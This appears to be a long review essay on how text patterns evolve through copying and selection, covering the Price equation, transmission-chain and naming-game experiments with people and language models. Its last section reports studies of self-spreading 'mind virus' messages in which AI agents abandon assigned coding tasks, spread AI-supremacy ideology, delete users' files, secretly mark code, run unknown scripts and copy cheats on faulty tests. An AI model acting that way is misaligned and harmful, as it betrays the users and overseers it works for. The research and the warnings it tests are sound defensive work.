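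Riis treats publication as the step where selection happens. In one illustration, a simple model learned from Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction, then from its own output, for ten generations. It picked each word based on the previous two. Without a filter, rare word sequences disappeared and the text became more generic. Riis then added a filter favouring words that let the model continue for several more steps. The model stayed within familiar sequences for longer, but its text became more repetitive. Both versions lost variety, the first through chance and the second through selection. Riis claims that modern language models are also pulled towards whatever mix of text the public record contains, but not that they follow the same equations.

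### The same equation inside training

A positive covariance isn't enough to identify its cause either. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive the Price equation for reinforcement learning, where each training update makes some of a model's answers more likely. Nothing is copied, and the ratio of an answer's probability after the update to its probability before takes the place of fitness. The average of any trait of the answers, such as length or flattery, changes by the covariance between that ratio and the trait. The equation's second term is zero because a given answer has the same traits whichever version of the model produces it.

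Soubki and colleagues tested this on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. The prompt included an answer suggested by another person, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestion was right 75% or 90% of the time in training, two of three runs produced a model that followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests. When it was right 10% or 25% of the time, or when there was no suggestion, the models did not develop this habit. The equation matched the measured change to within 0.016 on average, on a scale where 1 means always following the wrong suggestion.

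The reward favoured correct answers, and agreement was selected only because it tended to go with them. In Sober's terms, there was selection for correct answers and selection of agreement. An optimizer did this selecting, so a researcher who finds that a pattern's frequency follows the covariance term can't rule out a training reward from this alone. The researcher would also need to know whether w counts copies that readers made or updates that raised a score.

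### Chains that converge on what the copier expects

The biased copier in the worked example ends up at 83% whatever the starting share. Griffiths and Kalish (2007) prove a general result behind this in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*. They asked why human languages have so much in common, and considered a chain in which each person learns a language from the previous person's speech and then speaks to the next.

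Their learners are Bayesian. Each starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every hypothesis about the language. After hearing some speech, the learner uses Bayes' rule to update these probabilities, and the updated set is called the posterior. The learner then picks a hypothesis at random in proportion to the posterior, which is called sampling, and speaks accordingly. After enough generations, the probability that a learner speaks a given language equals the prior probability of that language, regardless of what the first speaker spoke.

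To see why, suppose one learner's language is a random draw from the prior. That learner will then produce each possible utterance with exactly the probability the next learner assigns it before hearing anything. Averaged over such speech, the next learner's posterior equals the prior, so the next language is also a draw from the prior. If learners can get from any language to any other and aren't stuck in a fixed cycle, a standard theorem guarantees that the distribution of languages approaches the prior from any start. Hearing more speech slows the approach but doesn't change the final distribution.

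With only two options, the end point depends on the two rates of switching. In the worked example it is 0.10/(0.10 + 0.02) = 83%, and each round closes 12% of the remaining gap. A Bayesian copier could produce exactly these rates. Suppose it believes in advance that five texts in six end with the line, and suppose about 1.8% of texts reach it with the line wrongly missing or wrongly present. It will mostly trust what it sees, but will sometimes decide that a missing line was originally there. After many rounds, five texts in six have the line.

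The result depends on the copier sampling its hypothesis. Suppose the same copier always chose the more probable hypothesis instead. If fewer than one text in six arrived garbled, it would reproduce each ending it saw. Garbling would be as likely to remove the line as to add it, so the share would settle at 50%. If more than one in six arrived garbled, the copier would ignore the ending it saw and always write the line, and the share would rise to 100%. Griffiths and Kalish found that for such learners the outcome depends on how much information gets through as well as on the prior.

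They also assume that all learners share the same prior and the same way of producing speech, and that each learns from one predecessor. *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents* (Smith, 2009) drops the last assumption. Its learners give one of two languages a prior probability of 60% and hear three utterances, each with a 5% chance of error. When all three come from one speaker, the share of the population using the favoured language settles at 60%. When they can come from different speakers, that share reaches about 98% from an even start, but the other language becomes dominant if the favoured one starts below about 45%. This is because learners who hear a mixture and have to choose one language favour the majority out of proportion to its size. Smith concludes that the learners' bias can't be safely inferred from the final population, though learners who realised that they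 were hearing several languages might behave differently.

Smith's caution applies to language models because they learn from enormous numbers of writers, but they don't have to settle on a single way of writing. Whether they sample is an open question, and *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) proposes a way to tell sampling from deterministic choice. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) uses chains to find models' priors, but notes that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners. That may matter less than it seems, because non-Bayesian learners behaved similarly in work by Ferdinand and colleagues, cited in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026). They too learned imperfectly and then imperfectly reproduced what they had learned. The broad prediction for AI text is that if models keep rewriting one another's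 output and nobody filters it, the text will move towards what the models were already likely to write, which could include a plea to be shared.

### Attraction or selection?

Scholars of culture have argued for decades about which term of the Price equation matters more. The anthropologist Dan Sperber and his colleagues stress the second. They argue that people usually rebuild ideas from partial evidence rather than copy them, and that because minds are alike, the rebuilt versions converge on certain forms, called attractors. Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich, who adapted the mathematics of population genetics to culture, put more weight on how people choose which ideas to adopt and whom to learn from.

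Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, argue that culture can be stable even if copying is poor. A student who sees a spelling mistake on the board writes the word correctly, so the standard spelling survives without faithful copying. They also imagine English speakers borrowing the Latin word "data". Each use of "dar-ta" leads on average to five more uses of "dar-ta" and four of "day-ta", which fits English better. Each use of "day-ta" leads to five more of "day-ta" and only 0.1 of "dar-ta". "Day-ta" starts out very rare and ends up at 86%. In the terms of the Price equation, selection favours "dar-ta", since each use leads to 9 later uses in all, compared with 5.1 for "day-ta", but "day-ta" still becomes more common because so many people who hear "dar-ta" change it.

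Henrich and Boyd replied to Sperber's school with a model in which selection beats attraction. Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015), in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, describe it using beliefs about the moon, which range from seeing it as a being with intentions to seeing it as a big rock. Mixed beliefs are possible but less coherent, so learners drift to one extreme or the other. If people are slightly more likely to learn from those who think the moon is a rock, that belief takes over no matter how strongly the other one attracts people, provided somebody starts out near it. Strong attraction helps selection here because it quickly sorts everyone into two camps. Learners then stay in their teacher's camp, so the balance can change only through whom people choose to learn from.

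Claidière and Sperber objected to two assumptions in this model. One is that the belief people prefer to copy is an attractor. If people most admired a mixed theory of the moon, the population would end up at whichever extreme attracted that theory, and nobody would hold the mixed theory. The other is that learners never move from one attractor to the other. If they sometimes do, the outcome depends on the strengths of both attraction and biased copying.

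The second objection seems right. In the worked example, any advantage is enough to win in a large enough population if copiers never add or drop the line, but an advantage of 1.2 isn't enough if they drop it from a fifth of copies. So it matters how often copying turns one version into another, and that will differ from case to case. Chain experiments, which rule out selection by giving every version exactly one successor, show that copying can produce large, systematic changes.

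Acerbi and Mesoudi think there is no real conflict. Boyd and Richerson's models already include "guided variation", in which people modify what they learn in a consistent direction, and this looks identical to attraction in the narrow sense. Claidière and colleagues sometimes use "attraction" more broadly, with selection as a special case, but then it covers almost any change that isn't random. Morin (2016) replies in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution* that a disagreement remains, because attraction theorists hold that culture spreads mainly through abilities such as argument, communication and selective trust, whose purpose may not be faithful copying.

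Some of the dispute is about what counts as the same pattern. Acerbi and Mesoudi point out that people who retell Cinderella keep the plot but change the words, so transmission is faithful at one level and not at another. Similarly, a reader who rewrites "pass this on to someone who needs it" as "share this with a friend" changes the wording but keeps the request to share. A researcher who counts exact wordings will find a high loss rate and little room for selection, while one who counts requests will find the opposite. Either count is valid, but researchers have to say which pattern they mean before they measure its fitness.

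### Patterns moving between people and models

Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition spaces*, outline a model with both forces for a population that includes people and language models. They call the patterns memes and write xᵢ for how common meme i is in everything that people and models produce:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄) + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ − xᵢ Σⱼ Mⱼᵢ

The left side is the rate at which meme i becomes more or less common. The first term on the right is selection, which makes a meme more common if its fitness fᵢ is above the average, f̄. The other two terms describe changes during copying. Mᵢⱼ is the rate at which meme j turns into meme i, so the second term adds up what meme i gains from other memes, and the third adds up what it loses to them. The equation has no term for chance, so it describes populations large enough for drift to be negligible.

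People and models differ in how long they retain what they have read. Each group has an exposure to each meme, Eᵢ, which follows

dEᵢ/dt = α(Nxᵢ − Eᵢ)

where N is the total rate at which people and models produce text. The constant α sets how fast old exposure fades, and Solé and colleagues make it larger for people, who mostly remember recent things, than for models, which retain old text. If α were 0.5 a month for people and 0.05 for models, people's exposure to a meme that had vanished would halve in about six weeks and models' exposure in about fourteen months. (These rates are only for illustration.)

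The rate Mᵢⱼ at which one meme changes into another then depends on exposure. It is the sum of one term for people and one for models. Each term multiplies the group's exposure to meme j by the similarity between the two memes and by a constant for the group's influence. "Pass this on" would therefore turn into "share this" more often than into a recipe, and more often still when people and models have seen a lot of it.

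In Solé and colleagues' equations, people's and models' exposure to a meme both settle at Nxᵢ if its share is steady, so the difference in memory matters only while shares are changing. If the amount of text doubles, exposure eventually doubles and so do the rates at which memes change into one another, but the differences in fitness stay the same. A large increase in machine-written text would therefore make selection less important relative to change during copying. That may be true, but it follows from how they set up the equations, and they don't test it against data.

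A more serious problem is that, in this model, exposure to a meme affects only how that meme turns into others. Once nobody is writing "pass this on", the line can come back only as a variant of another meme still in circulation, however much of it the language models have stored. Real language models can produce a line from old training data when no recent text contains it. The biased copier in the worked example can too, since it adds the line to texts that lack it even when the line's share is zero. A fuller model would need a term for this, because a pattern that language models keep reintroducing can survive without any advantage among readers.

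## Experiments that pass text along a chain of people or models

On a real forum, researchers rarely know which text came from which, so they struggle to explain why a pattern became common. A transmission chain avoids this problem by controlling the copying. The first participant reads a text and reproduces it, the second reproduces the first participant's version, and so on, as in the game of telephone. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett reported experiments of this kind in 1932. The experimenter has every version and knows which one it came from. If the texts begin to look designed, the experimenter can also ask the participants whether they were trying to design anything.

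### An alien language with no designer

Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008), in *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, passed a made-up language along chains of people. The language had words for 27 pictures, one for each combination of three shapes, three colours and three movements. At the start, every picture had its own random label of two to four syllables. Each participant studied 14 of the pictures with their labels, which were presented as words in an alien language, and then typed a label for all 27, including the 13 they had not studied. These answers became the next participant's language, with a new random set of 14 to study. There were four chains of ten people, and each chain started from a different random language.

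The vocabulary shrank from 27 words to an average of about ten after two people and fewer than four after ten people. The surviving words followed a pattern. By the eighth person in one chain, "tuge" meant anything moving horizontally, "poi" meant anything spiralling, and the word for a bouncing object depended on its shape. Someone who studied half of that language could work out the rest. Near the end of some chains, participants reproduced all 27 answers perfectly. The average copying error fell by 0.75 between the first and last generations, on a scale from 0 (identical words) to 1 (completely different words).

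The language had become easy to learn partly by losing its words for colours, which made it less useful. Kirby and colleagues then ran a second experiment with four new chains of ten people. The only change was that if a word stood for several pictures, they kept just one of those pictures, chosen at random, in the set that the next person studied. The average vocabulary then stayed between about 14 and 20 words, and a different kind of structure appeared. By the ninth person in one chain, every word but one had separate parts for colour, shape and movement. The copying error fell again, by 0.43.

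None of the participants tried to create either kind of structure. They thought they were reproducing the alien's language as well as they could, and none guessed that they were part of a chain. Many did not notice that the test included pictures they hadn't studied. One participant remarked that "color is not important to these aliens", attributing to the imaginary aliens' priorities a pattern that other people's copying errors had produced.

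Production bias explains part of this, since chains tend to drift towards what learners already expect. But it can't explain why the two experiments had different results, because the learners and their instructions were essentially the same in both. The difference came from the filter, a form of selection among words that the participants didn't know about. In the first experiment, a word that stood for nine pictures could appear nine times in the next person's study set, but in the second it could appear only once. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*, a later review, describes languages in such chains as systems that "spontaneously adapt to aid" their own survival. The phrase is shorthand, like Dawkins's remark about genes trying to increase their numbers.

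### What people remember and what they choose to tell

Stories also change in consistent directions as people retell them. *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments* (Acerbi and Stubbersfield, 2023) describes a study in which Bebbington and colleagues had people pass on a story about a girl flying to Australia. Some of the events were good (she got moved to business class), some were bad (she sat near a man with a nasty cold) and some were ambiguous (a man took an old woman's bag, perhaps to help her). Bad events survived retelling more often than good ones. The ambiguous events mostly turned into bad ones, with the man who took the bag becoming a thief.

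People may remember a story well without wanting to tell it. Live Science's *Why Some Urban Legends Go Viral* reports on research in which people were willing to pass on legends about social relationships and legends about survival, but remembered the social information longer. When everyone in a chain has to retell the story, the experiment can measure only the effect of memory.

Heath, Bell and Sternberg (2001), in *Emotional Selection in Memes*, studied the choice to pass a story on. They picked 12 urban legends at random from a collection of 76 disgusting ones and wrote a mildly, a moderately and a highly disgusting version of each. In one legend, a man has a soda with a dead rat at the bottom. He notices the smell and doesn't drink in the mild version, drinks in the medium version, and also swallows pieces of the rat in the most disgusting version. Each of 42 students read all 12 legends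 at one level of disgust.

Heath and colleagues found that students were 0.71 points more willing, on a seven-point scale, to pass on the highly disgusting versions of 12 legends than the mild ones. The medium versions scored only 0.07 points above the mild ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The most disgusting version scored higher than the mild one for 10 of the 12 legends, even though students found these versions the least plausible. This study complements the chain experiments, in which each version gets one successor and researchers measure how the wording changes. Heath and colleagues fixed the wording and measured willingness to pass it on, which is close to fitness.

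People don't always pass on the stories they say they would, so Heath and colleagues also counted how many of ten urban-legend websites listed each of the 76 legends. They scored the legends for seven kinds of disgusting content, such as contact with bodily fluids or eating something that isn't food. Each additional kind raised a legend's chance of appearing on one more site by about 20%. This is weaker evidence about the public, because the people who ran the sites chose what to list and may have particularly liked disgusting stories. In another of their studies, students rated 112 existing legends, and disgust made no clear difference until the researchers accounted for how plausible and informative the stories seemed. The experiment with rewritten legends is more convincing because they directly changed how disgusting the stories were.

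Heath and colleagues tried to make the 12 legends more disgusting, but couldn't do so for about half of them. A legend could become this disgusting through long selection by people who like to pass on disgusting stories, or because one storyteller wanted to disgust people. The finished legend doesn't show which happened.

### Telephone games with language models

Acerbi and Stubbersfield gave the flight story to ChatGPT, along with material from four other human experiments. They used the January 2023 version throughout and, for most of the material, told it to make the story shorter and omit some information if necessary. Each experiment had five chains of three steps. ChatGPT favoured the same kinds of content as people did. The share of details it kept was about 12 percentage points higher for negative events than for positive ones, 32 points higher for social information than for other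 information, and 52 points higher for warnings of danger than for other statements about a product. The share was only about 6 points higher for details that fitted gender stereotypes than for those that did not.

Most of the change happened in the first step, and the story was broadly stable after that. Acerbi and Stubbersfield point out that one summary would have been enough to reveal the biases. They think the biases come from the model's training text, which people wrote and passed on according to their own preferences. If so, a production bias in a model partly reflects earlier selection by human readers.

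Longer chains can reveal changes that a single step doesn't. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran chains of 50 steps with six models and 20 starting texts, repeating each combination five times. Every model in a chain had the same instruction, either to rephrase the text, to take inspiration from it or to continue it. They measured how toxic, positive, difficult and long the texts were at each step.

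To find where a property was heading, they fitted a straight line that predicts its final value from its starting value:

final value = I + s × starting value

If the slope s is between −1 and 1, repeated chains approach a fixed point, I/(1 − s), which Perez and colleagues call the position of an attractor. The attractor's strength is 1 − s. For example, if I is 400 characters and s is 0.2 for text length, the attractor is at 500 characters. One 50-step chain would change a text of 1,000 characters to 600 and a text of 200 to 440. A second 50-step chain would bring them to 520 and 488.

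Every combination of model, instruction and property had an attractor. Toxicity fell very quickly to almost zero, and its attractors were stronger than those for the other three properties. Changes in length depended on the model, with GPT-3.5 tending to shorten texts and GPT-4o-mini tending to lengthen them. Attractors were weakest when models were told to rephrase the text and strongest when they were told to continue it, so models with more freedom moved further towards their own tendencies. The first step could also be a poor guide to later ones. In one comparison, a Mistral model started out less toxic than a Llama model, but the Llama model was much less toxic after nine steps.

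A straight line can give only one attractor for each property, which is sometimes too simple. With the two Llama models, texts ended up in two clusters, one more positive than the other. A single attractor for both clusters may lie between them, where there are few texts.

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) used a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, and ran 100 chains of 100 steps for each text. At every step, they told the model to share the important parts of the information with the next AI agent. They began with a 195-word news story about library renovations that contained 26 facts and other details. On average, fewer than nine of these survived, and most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps. The city's name survived in every chain, while quotations and expressions of doubt usually disappeared within a few steps. The text shrank to about 50 words. Some loss was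 to be expected because the instruction asked only for the important parts.

Ghafouri and Ferrara also wrote ten short texts about artificial sweeteners that gave the same facts with different degrees of certainty. On a scale from 0 (very hedged) to 10 (absolutely certain), the texts began between 2.4 and 7.2, and after 100 steps they had all converged on about 4.4. This qualifies their suggestion that the loss of hedges from the news story inflates certainty, because the texts that began confident became more cautious.

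A third text described three views on how organisations should handle personal data. On average, fewer than one of the three views survived. The models increasingly replaced "some people think this and others think that" with a framework for understanding the issue. The views mostly disappeared within 20 steps, but the framework language kept increasing through all 100. In another experiment, emotional language weakened, and language expressing morally charged negative emotions weakened the most. This doesn't contradict ChatGPT's preference for bad news in 2023, because a model can keep a bad event and describe it more calmly. The two experiments also used different models and instructions.

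People who read the texts from the end of the chains found them more polished and credible than the originals, though they remembered fewer facts. If readers also prefer to share text that seems credible, selection would push in the same direction as the models' production bias. Ghafouri and Ferrara did not measure whether readers shared the texts.

*Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) had models repeatedly rephrase sentences or translate them into French and back. Some chains soon stopped changing or alternated between two nearly identical versions, but others kept drifting when the models chose their words with some randomness.

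*Searching for Structure* (2024) adapted the alien-language experiment for pairs of language models, with new models learning part of the language from earlier ones. These languages also developed structure, and in one of them words for two objects ended in "pepi" and words for three ended in "pitite". This is weaker evidence that structure can arise without a designer than Kirby and colleagues' result, because the task required the models to communicate with each other and their training data may have included descriptions of such experiments.

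### Every text gets one successor

In all these chains, each text has exactly one successor, however appealing it is, so the selection term in the Price equation is zero. A single chain can therefore show production bias but not selection between texts.

The chain measures the copier's bias even if each fact in a story is treated as a separate pattern. The facts that survive have then been copied more than the ones that don't, but the copier alone determines which ones survive. If researchers put the forum's "pass this on" line into such a chain, they would learn how often models drop the line and how often they add it to texts that lack it. They would need a different experiment to learn whether readers repost the line.

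A chain also doesn't show why a model has its bias. A model that moderates every claim out of habit would produce the same chain as one that aims to sound moderate. Perez and colleagues looked for one possible cause by comparing two models with their base versions, which had no post-training. Post-training seemed to strengthen the pull towards low toxicity and weaken the pull towards a particular level of difficulty, so the bias depends partly on how developers train a model.

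The instructions given to the models also matter. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) repeated an earlier telephone game but removed the instructions about accuracy, telling the models only to relay the message. It used the same 20 starting texts under three sets of instructions, which made it possible to separate the effect of the wording from that of the model. Without such a comparison, a bias introduced by the prompt's writer could be mistaken for the model's own.

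Even a chain that runs through training can leave out competition between texts. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, each generation of a model learned from text the previous one had written. Every generation started from the same original model, so only the text could carry changes forward. But the chain had only one line of descent, with no rival texts for readers to choose between.

The simplest way to add competition is to give each participant several texts and let them choose which to pass on. The review *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes an experiment by Muthukrishna and colleagues in which people learned difficult skills such as tying complex knots. Skills improved much more in chains where each person could learn from five members of the previous generation than in chains where each could learn from only one. Learners who can see five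 attempts can select the best one to copy, but they can also combine ideas from several, so the improvement doesn't measure selection alone. Researchers can also breed messages to spread, but they are then optimizing the messages.

### Competing names in groups of models

Another design uses a population instead of a chain. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 copies of a language model play a naming game. In each turn, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters as a name. Both gained 100 points if they picked the same letter and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent could see the results of its last five turns. The researchers told each agent to maximise its own points but did not mention that it belonged to a group.

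With three of the four models tested, the whole population was using the same letter by about the fifteenth round. Groups of up to 200 agents agreed about as quickly. The letters competed because every agent had to choose one each time it played, and an agent whose choice failed usually switched to its partner's. The researchers gave each agent an aim, but that aim did not include agreement across the population. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) objects that researchers already knew that rewards for matching produce conventions. The agreement is therefore less surprising than the choice of letter.

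Some letters won more often than others, even when agents had shown no preference at the start. Ashery and colleagues traced how this happened in a game with two names, Q and M. A Llama 3.1 agent with no memory chose M 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with no preference. By its third turn, it chose M 56.3% of the time. After failing with M and then with Q, an agent chose M next 84.8% of the time, but after failing with Q and then with M, it chose Q only 45.1% of the time.

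Ashery and colleagues describe this as a collective bias that can emerge without individual bias, which is true of agents with empty memories. But each agent has the lopsided response to failure, and researchers could find it in a single model by giving it the right history. A follow-up from the same group, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), supports this reading. According to *In Search of Machine Normativity*, it measured each model's choices once and used the resulting probabilities to simulate large populations. As the populations grew, the bias became stronger until every group that reached agreement chose the same word. The population size needed for this ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words.

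Ashery and colleagues also showed that an established name could be overturned by adding agents that always used the losing name. In one case, a single such agent in a group of 48 was enough to make everyone switch, while in another, 67% of the group had to be such agents. One model's populations abandoned the weaker name without any such agents. Someone who saw only the names before and after a switch could not tell whether a deliberate campaign or a bias in the model had caused it.

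Critics have argued that language models in such games may just be repeating material about coordination from their training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) acknowledges that more work is needed and points to the results on group size. Familiarity with the game could explain why models match each other, but it doesn't easily explain why the same model settles on different letters in different runs.

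Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, removed the reward. One agent named an object, another recorded the name in its memory, and no one scored the result. Populations of GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 still reached agreement through drift. An early chance choice became evidence for the next agent, making that agent more likely to repeat it and pass it on. The number of interactions needed for agreement grew roughly with the square of the population size, as Tanaka's model predicts.

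The model also predicts when a slight preference will beat chance. With two names, the probability that the favoured name wins is approximately

1/(1 + e^(−mNh/α))

where N is the number of agents, m is the number of names in each message, h is the strength of the preference, and α is how far a listener's belief moves towards what it hears. Suppose that h is 0.01, so that an agent with evenly balanced beliefs says the favoured name 50.25% of the time. Suppose also that α is 0.2 and each message contains one name. The favoured name would win about 60% of the time among 8 agents and almost always among 800. In Tanaka's experiments with GPT-4o, the winner between "Dog" and "Cat" varied from run to run with 8 agents, and "Cat" won consistently with 800.

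Tanaka calls the second case selection, and the preference enters the equations in the same way as the forum request's advantage in reposts. Here, though, the advantage comes from what the speakers tend to say rather than from readers choosing between texts.

In these experiments any agent could meet any other, which is rarely true of people or AI agents online. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) gave each of 16 agents three fixed partners and varied the network and the length of the agents' memories to see when they would agree or split into groups. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) ran simulated populations for up to 100,000 rounds, and some still had not converged. On a forum where people mostly read posts from their own group, different endings could become standard in different groups even if the same chatbot wrote all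 the original replies.

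## Experiments with messages that spread between AI agents

The line "pass this on" spreads through the imaginary forum because a few human readers follow the instruction. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested whether AI agents would do the same, and their experiments are the most direct laboratory evidence on the question so far. They use the term "mind virus" for an idea or goal that leads agents who adopt it to pass it on. They first searched for messages that spread well, then studied what happened as agents passed the best ones along.

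### Six agents on a coding project

In the first set-up, six agents had 30 turns each on a shared software project. Five of them took tasks from a queue, worked on the same files, sent one another private messages and kept a memory file. The sixth could only send messages. Its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before anything else, contained an ideology and told the agent to spread it. The ideologies were concern for whales, rights for AI systems, AI supremacy over humans, and the supremacy of one country (China, the United States or Germany).

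At the end, the five agents learned that their context was about to be erased and had one last turn to write down what was important to them. Another model scored each memory file from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counted as adoption. An agent that retold a story about whales and asked others to pass it on scored 1. To score 3, it had to add something of its own, such as a plan for a conservation tool. This is a strict test of whether an agent has taken up a cause, but a message would fail it even if every agent repeated it word for word.

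Concern for whales and for AI rights generally spread more easily than the supremacist ideologies. In one run, agents using Claude Haiku 4.5 left their coding tasks to work on software for translating whale calls. AI supremacy spread among agents using Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, but not among those using Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Adoption was much lower when the sixth agent could reach only one other agent, which then had to persuade the rest. Much of the spread in this set-up therefore came from one persistent sender, which is closer to broadcasting than to copying.

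### Agents that meet once and forget

The second set-up tested whether a message could spread from agent to agent across many meetings. Two agents met, had ten turns each to talk, and then lost their context, keeping only their files. One file described the agent's character and goals, and the software inserted it into the system prompt whenever the agent restarted, as the popular agent program OpenClaw does. The researchers put the message in the first agent's character file. Any agent that adopted the message went on to meet new agents, while the others dropped out.

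Papadopoulos and colleagues ran a fixed number of meetings in each round and counted how many produced a new adopter. If each meeting produces a new adopter with probability p, the message becomes more common when each adopter meets more than 1/p others. Besides ideologies, they tested messages that asked for an action: writing an advertisement for a cryptocurrency, secretly marking files in a code repository, deleting a user's files, or running an unknown installation script. They found messages that spread for each action, and the success rates stayed roughly constant from round to round after a small early drop.

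How well the message spread depended heavily on where an agent saved it. Of the adopters, 88% saved it in the character file, and 55% of these agents' later meetings produced another adopter. For adopters that saved it elsewhere, the figure was only 17%, mostly because they didn't try to pass it on. For the number of adopters to keep growing, an agent that used the character file would need to meet about two new agents, and one that saved the message elsewhere would need to meet about six. A message's fitness therefore depends on the software around the model as well as on the wording.

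### Which agents resist

More capable models were not always more resistant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to the action messages. Even Sonnet agents that started with one in their character file deleted it and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant. GPT-5.4 had resisted AI supremacy on the coding project, but was about as susceptible to the action messages as Claude Haiku 4.5.

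Agents were easier to persuade if they had no task and no defined character. Those with a task often focused on it and failed to pass the message on. They were also more suspicious when the researchers presented the meeting as part of a social network. In a small replica of Moltbook, some posts persuaded the first agent that read them, but no repost persuaded the next agent unless a script did the copying. The researchers also searched the real Moltbook and found no clear case of sustained spread from agent to agent.

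A one-paragraph warning in agents' character files stopped the action messages completely. It described mind viruses and told agents not to comply if someone asked them to do something and pass it on. Some agents with the warning also persuaded the sender to delete its copy. The researchers then searched for messages that could get past the warning in Claude Haiku 4.5, but after 15 generations and more than 150 candidates, they had found none that spread beyond one meeting.

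Papadopoulos and colleagues think the warning works because the messages they found need an explicit instruction to spread, which is what the warning tells agents to look for. A pattern that spreads without such an instruction might be harder to notice. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) biased one agent towards a concept by putting unrelated text in its prompt. The bias spread through a network of six agents, weakening but not disappearing.

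The timing of an intervention may also matter. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that giving an agent a simple prior belief can stop it from accepting a claim, but that removing a claim from a population is harder than keeping it out.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied a behaviour that spread without any request to copy it. Agents worked on programming problems that included a faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating, and their instructions forbade cheating. Agents using one OpenAI model cheated 7% of the time when working alone and 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat that the team's records marked as accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

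Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see six neighbours' code, and planted one cheater in each network. None of the code was labelled as accepted. In networks where honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters reached 30% within four rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But on a second problem none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

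Agents had a reason to copy the cheat because it got their code through the test. Warnings about the faulty test held cheating in the networks to 12%, but they helped less than the warning about mind viruses did. In small teams, 20% of warned agents still cheated when the cheat they saw had no label, and 82% did when the records marked it as accepted. Warnings probably work best when the unwanted pattern is easy to recognise and nothing else in the agent's context endorses it.

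### Copying survives while the content fades

Papadopoulos and colleagues took the six ideological messages from the coding project and passed them through chains of up to ten meetings between agents. Three messages spread through all ten meetings, but the agents at the end of the chain showed little sign of holding the ideology. The researchers then searched for new messages, scoring each on whether it was still spreading and still conveying its ideology after two meetings. Some of the new messages kept their ideology for ten meetings. With others, agents' scores on questions about the ideology fell steadily while the adoption rate held up.

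An agent counted as an adopter if its files held something it was likely to pass on, whether or not that was the original idea, so a chain could continue after the idea had changed. In one chain, an argument for AI rights became a custom of treating the next agent as a real mind, and the part about rights disappeared. In another, a message about American dominance turned into concern for the stability of the Linux system the agents ran on.

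Each agent retold the message in its own words, usually making it more acceptable to agents like itself, much as models do in telephone-game studies. The message also blended with advice already in the character file, such as to be resourceful and direct.

Nothing in these ten-meeting chains favoured the ideology itself. An agent with a diluted message could have as many successors as one with the original, as long as it still passed something on. In Sober's terms, there was selection for being passed on, and the ideology survived only where copying happened to preserve it. Someone reading only the late messages might conclude that the chain existed to protect Linux, although nobody had set out to promote it. By contrast, in *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), agents often kept the goal but reworded the instruction to spread it.

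### Instructions to copy word for word

The search produced messages that avoided fading by telling agents to reproduce at least part of the message exactly. Papadopoulos and colleagues compare these messages to a quine, a computer program that prints its own source code. All four action messages included such an instruction.

A population with nobody directing it would not necessarily arrive at the same solution, because the researchers' scores rewarded accurate copying. They scored ideological messages on how much of the ideology survived, and action messages partly on whether agents carried out the action. On a forum without such a score, a message that lost its content could spread just as well if readers still reposted it. Accurate copying would be an advantage there only if the lost content was part of what made readers repost the message.

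### Where the mystical themes came from

Many of the successful messages described agents as nodes in a network, referred to resonance and echoes, and treated saving a file as a way to survive death. This mystical language may help messages spread, or it may be how Kimi K2.5, the model that wrote them, tends to write about spreading ideas.

To find out, Papadopoulos and colleagues asked Kimi K2.5 for ten new messages for each ideology and action, with no selection afterwards. They did this once with the prompt from their search and once with a version that left out wording likely to suggest the themes, such as references to memory loss. Another model checked which themes appeared in the new messages and in the ones that had scored well in the search.

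| Theme | New messages, reworded prompt | New messages, original prompt | Evolved messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resonance, waves, echoes, mirrors | 23% | 29% | 22% |
| Protocols and establishing order | 99% | 85% | 93% |
| Consciousness and persistence | 53% | 96% | 99% |
| Imitation engineering jargon | 75% | 36% | 45% |
| Agents as science-fiction "nodes" | 85% | 86% | 79% |
| A coming convergence or unity | 45% | 50% | 14% |

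With the original prompt, five of the six themes were about as common in new messages as in evolved ones (within nine percentage points). The sixth, talk of a coming convergence, was much rarer after selection. Production bias is therefore enough to explain why most of the themes appeared. The researchers' wording also contributed. The share of new messages mentioning consciousness and persistence fell from 96% to 53% when the references to memory loss were removed from the prompt.

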